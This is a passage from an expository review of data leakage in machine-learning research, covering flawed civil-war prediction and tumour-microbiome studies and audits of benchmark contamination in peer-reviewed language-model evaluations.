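- If a dataset has several records per person, the authors should say that they split it by person. The documentation of HaGRID, a large collection of hand-gesture images, does this in a sentence. Authors who don't mention it may still have done it. Overlap can also be legitimate, for example if a device will only ever serve the people who trained it.
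- A model that predicts the future needs a split by date. For a task in which nothing relevant changes over time, such as reading printed digits, a random split may be perfectly adequate.
- Training and test curves that nearly coincide may mean that the two sets share people or near-copies. They also occur when a task is easy and the training set is large.
- Some authors write that they kept the model with the best test score, as Liu and Szirányi did. Others say "test set" when they mean the tuning set, however, and have a separate set for the final result.
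- Scores that cannot all be true of the stated test set may come from oversampled test data. They may also come from a misprint, or from averaging over uneven groups.

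## Civil war and tumour microbes: leaks found only in code and data

Political scientists used to build statistical models of civil war mainly to explain past conflicts. Most used logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each factor a fixed weight and adds them up. From about 2016, several papers reported that more complex machine-learning models predicted wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan read the papers' code and found a leak in every paper they could check.

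### How they chose the papers

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) describe the search in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their study. They searched an academic literature database for papers from January 2016 to May 2021 with words such as "civil", "war" and "predicting" in the title or abstract, then added papers cited in a recent review of the field, for a total of 124. In 15 of these, researchers tried to predict civil war and tested their models on held-out data, and 12 of the 15 papers came with complete code and data.

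In the final article, Kapoor and Narayanan report errors in four of the 12 papers. These four were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models, and all had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

The count of four is a minimum. Kapoor and Narayanan generally ran a paper's code only if they had already noticed a problem while reading it, according to their first draft, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021). They could not check the three papers with incomplete materials.

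They ran the code of the four faulty papers unchanged, with the leaks still in it. The results almost exactly matched the published numbers for three of the papers. The fourth paper's code produced somewhat different numbers but the same ranking of models.

### Filling in missing values with the answers in view

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues published the earliest of the four papers, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, in 2016. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each record in the data covered one country in one year, with features such as national income and agricultural exports. The outcome was whether a civil war began that year, which happened in only 115 of 7,140 records.

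Because wars are rare, a model that always predicts peace is right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often use AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen war record than to a randomly chosen peace record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Muchlinski and colleagues tested their models on a separate dataset they had collected for the years after 2000. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all, although the split by date looks clean. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the paper did not report the missing values.

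Researchers often fill gaps with estimates, which they call imputation. It is legitimate in a prediction study if the estimates for the test set come from patterns in the training set and make no use of the test outcomes. The method in this paper worked differently:

1. The researchers put the training and test records into one table, including the column that recorded war or peace.
2. A program looked for patterns linking each variable to the others, and it treated the outcome as just another variable. Suppose that agricultural exports tended to be higher in the training records where war broke out.
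3. For a test record with no export figure, the program used the recorded outcome to choose one. A war record got a value typical of war and a peace record got a value typical of peace.
4. The researchers removed the outcome column and asked the model to predict it from the other variables, most of which the program had just filled in using that same outcome.

The features of the test records now contained the answers, even though the model had never trained on those records. The leak also helped random forests more than logistic regression. The imputed values for peaceful countries sat in a very narrow range, which a random forest can learn to recognise, while logistic regression can only treat a higher value as steadily raising or lowering the risk.

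Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with artificial data. They generated 2,000 records with a single variable, which was on average one unit higher for war than for peace but varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. Even the best possible rule would classify only about 69% of the records correctly. They then deleted up to 95% of the values, filled the gaps with the pooled method and tested a random forest on half the records. Accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting data should make prediction harder.

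### What remained after correction

Two of the other papers, Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), had the same problem. They used training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, and split it into training and test sets afterwards. The leak was smaller because about 17% of the original values were missing.

The remaining paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), used civil war as one of several examples. The features of its civil war model included variables from other researchers' lists of civil wars, such as the number of wars in progress, so the model's inputs already contained most of the information it was supposed to predict.

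The 2022 version gives scores before and after correction. The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression in each paper:

| Paper | Measure | Complex model: reported → corrected | Logistic regression: reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
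| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

Wang's advantage of 0.14 shrank to 0.01, and in the two papers above it the older method came out slightly ahead. The case of Kaufman and colleagues is less dramatic because they reported an advantage of only 0.3 percentage points. None of the corrected models beat a rule that repeats last year's outcome, which scores 0.975 on the same data.

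The correction removes the evidence that complex models are better at predicting civil war, but the corrected figures are not good estimates of how predictable civil war is. Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend testing on data with 95% of the values missing, even when the imputation is sound.

### Readers who had the code and missed the leak

The history of the 2016 paper suggests that reviewers needed more than the code to find the leak, because several people had examined the code before Kapoor and Narayanan did.

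Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) recall in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* that they collected new data for the test set because a reviewer suggested testing the models on completely different years. The suggestion was good, since this kind of test guards against leakage, but the leak entered while the researchers were preparing the test.

The journal, *Political Analysis*, also had a policy of checking authors' code. Its editor writes in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill, 2019) that staff replicated the analysis in-house but did not discover the errors. In 2017, two independent groups sent the journal criticisms based on the published code. Wang found that two of the graphs were wrong. Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg found that the paper described a test on new data that the code did not carry out.

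Muchlinski and colleagues admitted both errors. They said a team member had posted the wrong files and later lost parts of the originals, so they had rebuilt the analysis from scratch and obtained similar results. "We regret these mistakes, and we stand by our findings," they concluded. They mentioned having "imputed the values of some variables" only to explain why the new numbers differed slightly from the old ones.

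None of the critics had noticed the pooled imputation, and it remained in the revised code. In their reply, Muchlinski and colleagues cited results from Wang and from Colaresi and Mahmood to support their conclusion. Both papers depended on the dataset that Muchlinski's group had filled in, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Muchlinski and colleagues wrote this reply before Kapoor and Narayanan's study and do not appear to have published a response to its criticism. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Aaron Kaufman for responding quickly to drafts.

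Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. That seems right for the imputation error. Catching it also required knowing that imputing the training and test data together is a mistake in prediction. Political scientists had learned their methods from studies that aim to explain past events, where imputing the whole dataset at once is standard practice.

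### Cancer types written into rows of zeros

In the second case, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), published in Nature by Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues, reported that tumours contain distinctive mixtures of microbes. The researchers used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from patients with 33 types of cancer. Most of their models identified a cancer type from microbial DNA with 95–100% accuracy. For 20 types, they built models that used only traces of DNA in blood, which raised hopes of a blood test.

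Sequencing machines produce millions of short fragments of genetic code, called reads, from each sample. The researchers discarded reads that matched the human genome, compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes and counted the matches for each genus (a group of related species). They then adjusted, or normalised, the counts to remove differences between the laboratories that had processed the samples, and trained the models on the normalised counts.

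Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because the models relied on some genera that made no biological sense, such as organisms known only from the ocean, plants or extreme environments. For adrenal cancer, the most important feature was the virus *Hepandensovirus*. Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, said in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) that it infects shrimp. A reviewer could have noticed this too, but Gihawi and colleagues say that strange organisms were a reason to look at the data and not in themselves a fatal flaw.

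They downloaded 1,255 of the original samples, from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancers, and reprocessed about 10 billion reads. They found that the first filter had left between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads in the average sample. Many genomes in the microbial database contained stretches of human DNA labelled as bacterial, so the original study had counted human reads as bacteria. In the bladder samples, it had found an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*, whereas the new count was 36.

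The counting error made the data unreliable, but the leak came from the normalisation. In the original study's data, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any *Hepandensovirus* reads, and it was not an adrenal tumour. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, while almost all other samples had higher values. A model could identify 90% of the adrenal tumours from this meaningless value alone, with only 77 false positives among all the other samples.

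Other cancers had similar tags. All 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer had zero reads for *Mulikevirus*, but normalisation gave lower values to healthy tissue than to tumours. The model for that cancer weighted this virus more heavily than any other microbe.

Gihawi and colleagues then ran a test to isolate the leak. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a model could learn from. They replaced each zero with the normalised value from the original study and ran that study's code. Across 32 cancer types, the resulting models typically identified 94% of the tumours of a given type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. For 14 types, they performed as well as the published models or better.

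Normalisation can turn a zero into a tag. Programs usually take logarithms and adjust for the total number of reads in a sample. Zero has no logarithm, so a program first adds a small constant, and two zeros from different samples can then become different numbers. If those numbers depend on something that differs between cancers, they carry information about the cancer. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly where the original analysis went wrong, but they suggest that the leak may have occurred in a "supervised" step, in which the program takes as input the sample information it should preserve.

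### The defence and the retraction

In their reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues point out that they had stated in their 2020 paper that the normalisation program did not receive the cancer type. A reviewer who checked the methods section for this leak would therefore have found a statement ruling it out.

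The statement may well be true even if the leak is real. Different sequencing centres handled different mixtures of cancers, so a value that depends on the centre can also carry information about the cancer. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a later review, lists the main sources of false signals in samples with few microbes, including centre effects that correlate with clinical variables.

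Sepich-Poore and colleagues tested for bias by analysing data from seven sequencing centres separately. Within each centre, models trained on raw counts did about as well as models trained on normalised counts, and they relied on similar genera. The researchers concluded that normalisation had not created the signal. This is reasonable evidence that the raw counts differed between cancers. It is weaker evidence about the published models, which used samples pooled from different centres, and it doesn't explain why the models worked on rows of zeros.

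The mislabelled human reads could also make raw counts differ between cancers. Sepich-Poore and colleagues reply that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human sequences, and that their critics never examined that database. They attribute most of the extra human reads to a newer reference genome, which did not exist when they did the original work. A single affected genome can attract a huge number of reads, though, so a figure of 1% does not mean that few reads were mislabelled. But they also repeated the whole analysis with stricter filters, including their critics' procedure, and report that they still found differences between cancers.

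Nature retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, four years and three months after publication. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers examined both the criticism and the response and confirmed that some of the conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Knight still maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

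George Austin and Tal Korem, who had helped write the 2024 defence, later argued that normalisation can reasonably produce such values in features that are mostly zero. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, denies that their theory undermines his group's results, though he does not object to the theory itself. He challenges them to replicate one of their examples, a link between kidney cancer and a bacterium known only from a Siberian soda lake.

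Salzberg's group has also recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reports that many of the earlier counts were more than 1,000 times too high. Salzberg told ecancer that the group found no associations with microbes for many types of cancer (*In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*). Some of the same people made the 2023 criticism, so the recount is not an independent check on it.

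By the time the Nature article was retracted, other papers had cited it 610 times, and it had been central to the founding of a company, Micronoma. More than a dozen studies had reused its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of these, on predicting cancer survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results with updated methods (*Retraction Note*). The journal iMeta published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about another, on adrenal cancer.

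Reviewers of these follow-on papers were less able to find the leak than the original reviewers, because it was already in the file the new authors had downloaded. Those authors could split the data perfectly and describe every step they took without revealing it. The civil war data used by Wang, and by Colaresi and Mahmood, also contained a leak before they began their work.

The full reanalysis was far beyond what a reviewer could do. The test with zeros took much less work, since it needed only the raw counts, the normalised counts and the authors' code, but somebody had to think of it first.

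### Forty-one reviews in 30 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan have continued to collect reports of leakage since their 2023 article. As of May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 papers, from 30 fields, that together had found errors involving leakage in 648 studies. The fields include law, mining, nutrition and dermatology.

Any error rate calculated from these reviews depends heavily on which reviews are on the list. Twenty of the 41 state how many studies they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. In one review of neuroimaging, 15% of the studies were affected, while in satellite imaging all 17 were. A single review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 648 studies, almost a quarter. Researchers are also more likely to review a field in which they already suspect a problem.

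Kapoor and Narayanan present their collection as a lower bound on the number of affected papers, not as a coherent sample. The count is low partly because different fields use different names for the same mistakes, which makes reports hard to find. Also, most of the reviews looked only at the text of the studies, which would not have exposed the errors in any of the four faulty civil war papers.

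The counts also depend on what qualifies as an error. The 2022 version listed all 62 studies in a review of radiology as having errors, whereas the 2024 list includes 16.

### Asking authors to argue that there is no leak

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet is meant to reveal hidden steps. Authors must defend one claim for each family of leakage: that training and test data never mixed at any stage, that every feature would legitimately be available, and that the test set represents the cases the paper is about.

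To answer properly, Muchlinski and colleagues would have had to explain how they filled the gaps in the test set. A reviewer who knew the problem could then have recognised it without opening the code. Kaufman and colleagues would have had to justify using counts of ongoing wars to predict war. Authors can justify a group of features together if the same argument covers all of them.

There is little evidence that the form works. Kapoor and Narayanan applied it to the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. But they already knew what the errors were, and they didn't test whether the original authors would have given revealing answers. Someone who doesn't know that pooled imputation is wrong might write that the test data came from later years and were completely separate. They also didn't test whether reviewers with a completed form find more leaks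 than reviewers without one, or how often the form leads to false alarms.

They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on the form without the code and data, that a wrong answer may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have had doubts, and that authors and reviewers both need some expertise in machine learning. The tumour study illustrates the danger of false reassurance, because its authors had already stated that normalisation had no access to the cancer type and would presumably have written the same on a form.

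REFORMS, the checklist that the Princeton group announced along with its criticism of the hit-song study, covers leakage as well as topics such as the purpose of a study, the quality of its data and the uncertainty of its results. To complete the leakage items, authors justify the separation of training and test data, explain how they handled duplicates and related records, and defend their choice of features.

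It is sensible to report uncertainty when comparing models, but nine of the 12 civil war papers with complete code and data did not. Reviewers could have spotted that omission without any code. One of the nine papers tested its models on only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that have adopted them. Better reporting gives reviewers more information, but this evidence doesn't show whether they then catch more leaks.

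## Audits of peer-reviewed language-model evaluations

Kapoor and Narayanan could prove the leaks in the civil war papers because they had the data and the code. Researchers who check papers on language models for contamination rarely have the models' training data, so they have to rely on what the papers report and what is publicly known about each model. Three groups have used this approach in audits, systematically checking many papers for a named list of flaws. In one audit, 65% of the papers had at least a likely leak. In another, 33% mentioned contamination as a problem. In the oldest, researchers had sent data to a company that might train on it in 42% of the papers. These figures measure different things, and none of them is the share of papers with inflated scores.

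### Exposure, risk and proven inflation

Exposure means that a developer could have collected the test items for training, for example from a public website or its own servers. Risk is a judgement that the developer probably trained on them and that this may have raised the score. Proving inflation requires showing that the model trained on the items and measuring how much this raised its score.

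The clearest evidence that leakage raises scores comes from researchers who deliberately train models on test data. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters that, after training on the test data, beat models with 65 billion on most tasks. The cause is certain because the researchers controlled the training, but they built these models for an experiment.

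The most direct evidence of contamination in a model that someone else trained is that it can reproduce test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests for such evidence in four models with public weights, using 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model continue generating text after it answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, including the official solutions and, in one case, a typo. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, the models' average scores fell by 1.3 to 16.6 points, and ERNIE dropped from first place to last.

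Even these figures only approximate the inflation. Marking the items wrong overstates it by also removing credit for questions the model could have answered without having seen them. In the terms of the earlier formula, this subtracts *cm*, while the inflation is *c*(*m* − *a*). The method can also understate the inflation, because it misses items that a model learned from but cannot recite.

The audits contain no evidence of this kind about the papers they cover.

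### Seventy-two papers on security

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, searched everything that eight leading computer security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. From more than 1,000 candidates, they selected 72 peer-reviewed papers that either used a language model for a security task, such as finding flaws in software, or studied the security of language models themselves.

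Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine "pitfalls", including data leakage. Two of them read each paper independently, following written guidelines, and then discussed their differences. If a pair could not agree, a group of ten settled the matter, which happened for 25 of the 648 labels. For data leakage, the final labels were:

| Label | Meaning | Papers | Papers that discussed the problem |
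|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Leakage affects all the results | 15 | 7 |
| Partly present | Leakage affects some of the results | 5 | 2 |
| Likely present | Leakage is probable, but there is no explicit evidence | 27 | 1 |
| Any other label | Not present, not applicable or unclear from the text | 25 | – |

The first three rows add up to 47 papers, or 65%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Evertz and colleagues give 57%, which does not match these counts.) Without the "likely" cases, the total is 20 papers, or 28%.

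To apply the "likely" label, a reader mainly compares the date the test set appeared online with the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more text. If someone posted a benchmark in 2020 and a developer trained a model on web text up to 2023, the training data may well include the benchmark.

That is not proof, because the developer's software may have missed the page, or the developer may have filtered the benchmark out. The training data may have included the questions without the answers. The model may have been trained on the items only once, among trillions of words, and learned nothing useful from them. Under the guidelines, auditors should expect "likely present" in most cases, because companies rarely disclose their training data. The 27 papers therefore show how often researchers test models with undisclosed training data on material that was already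 public, but not how often this changed a result.

The guidelines also allow the label "present" without clear proof if the test data were very probably in the training data and researchers widely assume so, as with Wikipedia. Evertz and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 papers received the label on this basis. To avoid damaging reputations, they also don't say which papers had which pitfalls, so outsiders cannot check the labels against the papers.

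The auditors found leakage hard to judge, even though they were specialists with written instructions who knew they were looking for it. Their agreement on leakage was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average across the nine pitfalls was 0.55. Some of the disagreements may have been only about whether to call a leak "present" or "likely", since the measure doesn't distinguish these from disagreements about whether there was a problem at all.

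### What the reviewers of these papers could have noticed

Authors discussed leakage in 10 of the 47 papers (21%). They did so in nine of the 20 papers with the stronger labels but only one of the 27 with a likely leak.

Reviewers could have noticed many of these omissions even without access to the training data. The release date of a public test set is usually easy to find, and some companies publish their models' training cutoffs. A reviewer who compared the two dates could have asked for a warning or for tests on newer material.

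This check is harder if the paper doesn't identify the model precisely. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, and their training data may end at different dates. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers lacked details needed to identify the models, and that another nine lacked them for some of the models. None of the authors acknowledged this. The criterion was strict, since a paper met it if even one detail was missing, such as the model's compression level. Some of these papers may still have contained enough information to find the training cutoff.

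### Creating a leak, and looking for one

Evertz and colleagues tested how much leakage can matter by training a small model, CodeT5+, to recognise security flaws in software. They used three public datasets of program functions labelled as vulnerable or safe. For each dataset, they trained one model on a clean split and five more with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set added to the training data.

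Leaking 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed flaws against false alarms, by about 0.08 to 0.11. The score then rose almost linearly as the researchers leaked more. This matches the predicted gain of *c*(*m* − *a*), where *c* is the share of the test set leaked, and *m* and *a* are the model's scores on seen and unseen items. With *c* = 0.2, the observed gain corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.40 to 0.55 between the two scores. This is only approximate because F1 is not a simple average over items.

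The experiment shows that leakage inflates scores, but subtracting 0.08 would not reliably correct the scores in the 47 papers. CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked items ten times, with the correct labels, while a large language model may see a public test item only once or twice, perhaps without its label. Evertz and colleagues describe the effects in their experiments as illustrative lower bounds. For leakage, that seems doubtful, because contamination in practice could easily have a smaller effect.

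The researchers also looked for signs of leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used PrimeVul, a dataset of security flaws from well-known public software projects, which could plausibly have been in the models' training data. They gave each model the first half of 100 commit messages, the notes programmers write when they change code, and the first half of 100 functions, and asked it to complete them. No model completed any message or function, even when the researchers accepted answers that shared only 75% of their words with the original.

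The researchers suspected that safety training might be preventing the models from reciting what they had memorised. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 complete commit messages, but it still reproduced none. They also searched the web collections that OpenAI listed as sources for GPT-3 and found no pages from the projects in PrimeVul.

Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely for PrimeVul. It is good evidence that the models had not memorised the dataset word for word, but weaker evidence against subtler forms of contamination. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues had already pointed out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) that such tests detect only near-complete memorisation, and that some companies filter out answers that copy training text. The tests also asked for notes and code, and a model could have learned which functions were vulnerable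 without being able to reproduce either. Other researchers have developed statistical tests for fainter traces of contamination.

Still, "likely present" should be read cautiously, because PrimeVul seemed an obvious candidate for contamination and a direct search found no sign of it.

In their instructions for repeating the search, Evertz and colleagues estimate that it takes ten minutes of human work and one to five hours on an ordinary desktop computer. Many of the 72 papers could have included a similar search of their own test sets. A positive result would have been very informative, and even a negative one would have ruled out the crudest form of the problem.

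### How often software engineers mention contamination

Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, examined whether authors mention contamination at all. They started with the 692 papers in the main research track of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) from 2023 to 2025. Using a keyword search followed by reading, they identified 174 papers that reported an experiment with a language model.

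They then read a random 80 of the 388 papers that the keyword search had rejected and found three more, for a total of 177. At that rate, the 308 unread papers would contain about a dozen more, too few to change the results much.

The table shows how many of the 177 papers mention contamination as a threat to their results, and how many include at least one closed model:

| Year | Papers | Mention contamination | Use a closed model |
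|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 6 (18.8%) | 10 (31.3%) |
| 2024 | 55 | 14 (25.5%) | 30 (54.5%) |
| 2025 | 90 | 38 (42.2%) | 66 (73.3%) |
| Total | 177 | 58 (32.8%) | 106 (59.9%) |

Williams and colleagues see an upward trend in reporting, from 18.8% to 42.2%, but authors may not have become much more careful. Over the same period, they moved from smaller open models to closed ones such as GPT-4, for which contamination is a more obvious worry. In both 2023 and 2025, about six papers mentioned contamination for every ten that used a closed model. This comparison is crude because the published counts don't show whether the papers that mentioned contamination were the ones that used closed models. Many models with public weights also have undisclosed training data.

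The 119 papers that don't mention contamination are not necessarily contaminated. Some may have used new test data or a model with known training data, so their authors may have seen no need to discuss it. Among the papers that do mention contamination, the mention can be a single sentence, and Williams and colleagues note that some authors acknowledged the problem without doing anything about it. Only three of the 177 papers were specifically about contamination or memorisation.

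*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) discusses contamination more fully. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI doesn't disclose its models' training data, report a leakage test they ran on code written by GPT-4, and conclude that the effect on their results was minimal. They also used the models only through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI's policy was not to train on data it received that way. This gives reviewers an argument they can assess, which a sentence saying that contamination "may be a threat" does not.

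*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that authors report each threat together with what they did about it. One of its examples is ClassEval, a programming benchmark whose makers wrote the problems by hand to limit leakage.

Counting by paper can also hide gaps. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a study of how software engineers use language models in their own research, counts threats separately for each task a model performed, because some researchers used a model for several tasks and discussed the risks of only some of them. Similarly, a paper that tests a model on five benchmarks but discusses contamination for only one would count as a "mention" in the ICSE audit.

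### Precautions that work and precautions that don't

Williams and colleagues list the precautions they found in the papers, and these differ a lot in strength.

Test data created after the model's training cutoff is the most convincing safeguard against contamination, because the developer cannot have collected material that did not exist yet. A dataset from 2024 is therefore safe for a model whose training data end in 2023, but possibly not for its successor.

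Some researchers rewrite familiar problems, for example by changing the names in a program without changing what it does. A model that has memorised the original wording will then do worse, but one that has learned the solution may still recognise it. Others remove duplicates between their own training and test sets, which prevents leakage from that training set but not from data the model's developer had already used.

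Researchers also cite ablation studies, in which they remove part of their method and show that the score falls. Williams and colleagues accept this as evidence that the gain comes from the method. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the removed part may have been helping the model retrieve a memorised answer. Williams and colleagues also list "zero-shot" testing, in which the model gets a question without worked examples, as a way to reduce recall of exact matches. This offers little protection, because a model that memorised the question in training can still recall the answer.

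Reviewers of these papers often had less material to examine than reviewers of other papers at the same conference, judging by what later became public. ICSE gives badges to papers whose authors submit their artifacts for a separate evaluation. Of the papers with language-model experiments, 18.6% had the "Artifact Available" badge, compared with 41.4% of the rest. Nine papers had dead links, and two of those had the badge.

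The two audits probably share some papers, since Evertz and colleagues also covered ICSE in 2023 and 2024. In those two years, 20 of the 87 papers in the ICSE audit (23%) mentioned contamination, close to the 21% in the security audit, which counted only papers with at least a likely leak.

### Test questions typed into ChatGPT

The oldest audit is mainly of historical interest because it covers ChatGPT's first year. Balloccu and colleagues presented it in March 2024 at a European conference on language technology. They collected 255 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 and found 212 in which researchers evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT.

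Even a secret test set can reach a model's developer, because researchers have to send a closed model the questions in order to test it. At the time, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on material received through its API. Researchers who pasted a benchmark into the website therefore gave OpenAI questions it could train on, along with instructions for answering them.

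Researchers used the ChatGPT website for 90 of the 212 papers (42%). Most did so before OpenAI opened its API for ChatGPT on 1 March 2023, but some were still using the website in September, often because it was free. Some also gave it the correct answers, for instance as worked examples. Balloccu and colleagues consider this the worst case.

"Leak, Cheat, Repeat" estimates that 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. The total depends on assumptions, including that researchers sent the whole dataset if their paper didn't mention sampling. Almost 94% of the items come from datasets counted whole, without separating training and test data, and 5.6% come from sets that the papers identified as test or tuning data. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out everything that researchers typed in and never published.

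These findings show only that data was exposed to OpenAI. The company said it might train on such conversations, but outsiders don't know which ones it used. Users could opt out, and Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the researchers whose papers they reviewed had done so, though a paper might not mention it. They left measuring the effect on scores to future work.

Leakage by this route could affect researchers who later test a newer version of the model on the same questions. It does not cast doubt on the scores in the 90 papers themselves, because a model cannot have trained on a conversation that hasn't happened yet. Reviewers of the later work could not know about the leak unless they had read the earlier papers and checked how each group had used ChatGPT.

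### A before-and-after test with an unclear result

In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) investigated whether exposure to test data had raised ChatGPT's score. In December 2022, another group had posted a paper testing whether ChatGPT could tell if tweets supported or opposed a person or policy. After OpenAI had updated the model several times, Aiyappa and colleagues asked two later versions the same kind of question, using the same public datasets.

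On 860 tweets from one dataset, the version of 30 January 2023 scored an average of 12.5 points higher than the original, and the version of 13 February scored 6.1 points higher. On another dataset, which the earlier group had also used, the February version gained 0.7 points.

The January result is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the exposed tweets. But such training doesn't easily explain why half the gain disappeared two weeks later, or why the other dataset hardly benefited. OpenAI may simply have improved the model. The researchers also changed their procedure between the two tests. In January they entered many tweets into one conversation, while in February they started a new conversation for each tweet. They write that their result can neither prove nor disprove that a leak occurred or affected the scores.

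Balloccu and colleagues accurately cite this study as showing that ChatGPT improved on benchmarks after exposure to them, but the cause of the improvement remains unknown.

### Comparing reviewed papers with preprints

A preprint is a paper that its authors have posted publicly before peer review, or without it. Of the 212 papers on ChatGPT, 70 had passed peer review and 142 were preprints. Balloccu and colleagues compared the two groups on several points of good practice:

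| | Peer-reviewed (70) | Preprints (142) |
|---|---|---|
| Provided both the prompts and a code or data repository | 34 (49%) | 72 (51%) |
| Reported the model version | 29 (41%) | 33 (23%) |
| Made no comparison with an open model or other method | 30 (43%) | 71 (50%) |
| Compared models on unequal samples | 34 (49%) | 54 (38%) |
| Compared models on equal samples | 6 (9%) | 17 (12%) |

The percentages are calculated from the counts, so two of them are a point higher than the paper's rounded figures (48% for prompts and code, 40% for model version).

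Peer-reviewed papers did clearly better than preprints only on reporting the model version, which was also the only difference too large to attribute easily to chance. They were slightly less likely to omit a comparison. But of the papers that did compare ChatGPT with something else, 34 of 40 peer-reviewed papers used unequal samples, compared with 54 of 71 preprints.

When sample sizes were unequal, researchers had usually tested ChatGPT on a random part of a benchmark and the other models on all of it. Some used only 10 to 50 questions for ChatGPT. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which can easily be larger than the difference between two models.

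Comparison with older methods also matters for contamination, because a method that learned only from a benchmark's official training set provides a reference score that web text cannot have inflated. Williams and colleagues found that 27 of 32 ICSE papers from 2023 (84%) included a comparison with at least one method that was not a language model, but only 51 of 90 from 2025 (57%) did.

The table does not measure how peer review changes a paper, because its two columns contain different papers. The groups are also not cleanly separate, since 43 of the 142 preprints passed peer review and appeared in print while the audit was under review. Moving them to the other column would give 113 reviewed papers and 99 preprints, but Balloccu and colleagues don't report how those 43 papers did on each point.

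This could change even the clearest result. If none of the 43 had reported the model version, the share among reviewed papers would be 26%, below the 33% among the remaining preprints. If all 33 preprints that reported the version were among the 43, the share would be 55% among reviewed papers and zero among the remaining preprints. Both extremes are unlikely but consistent with the published counts.

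Other differences between the groups could also matter. Papers that had passed review by October 2023 were probably among the earlier ones, written when few researchers knew that the version mattered. Authors may also follow a conference's checklist before any reviewer sees their work. Measuring the effect of review would require comparing the same papers before and after it, or accepted papers with rejected ones.

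The table also has no direct data on leakage. Balloccu and colleagues don't report how many of the 90 papers that exposed data had passed review, so the audit cannot show whether reviewers discouraged the practice.

At least 34 papers with unequal samples, and 30 with no outside comparison, passed peer review. Some of the 30 may have had a good reason to omit a comparison, for example if they were small case studies. Reviewers could have noticed either problem without code or training data, though unequal samples could be easy to miss. Balloccu and colleagues found that authors often stated the size of the full benchmark prominently and put the number of questions they had used in a footnote, the limitations section or an appendix.

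## Qwen2.5 and MATH-500: reinforcement learning on a memorised benchmark

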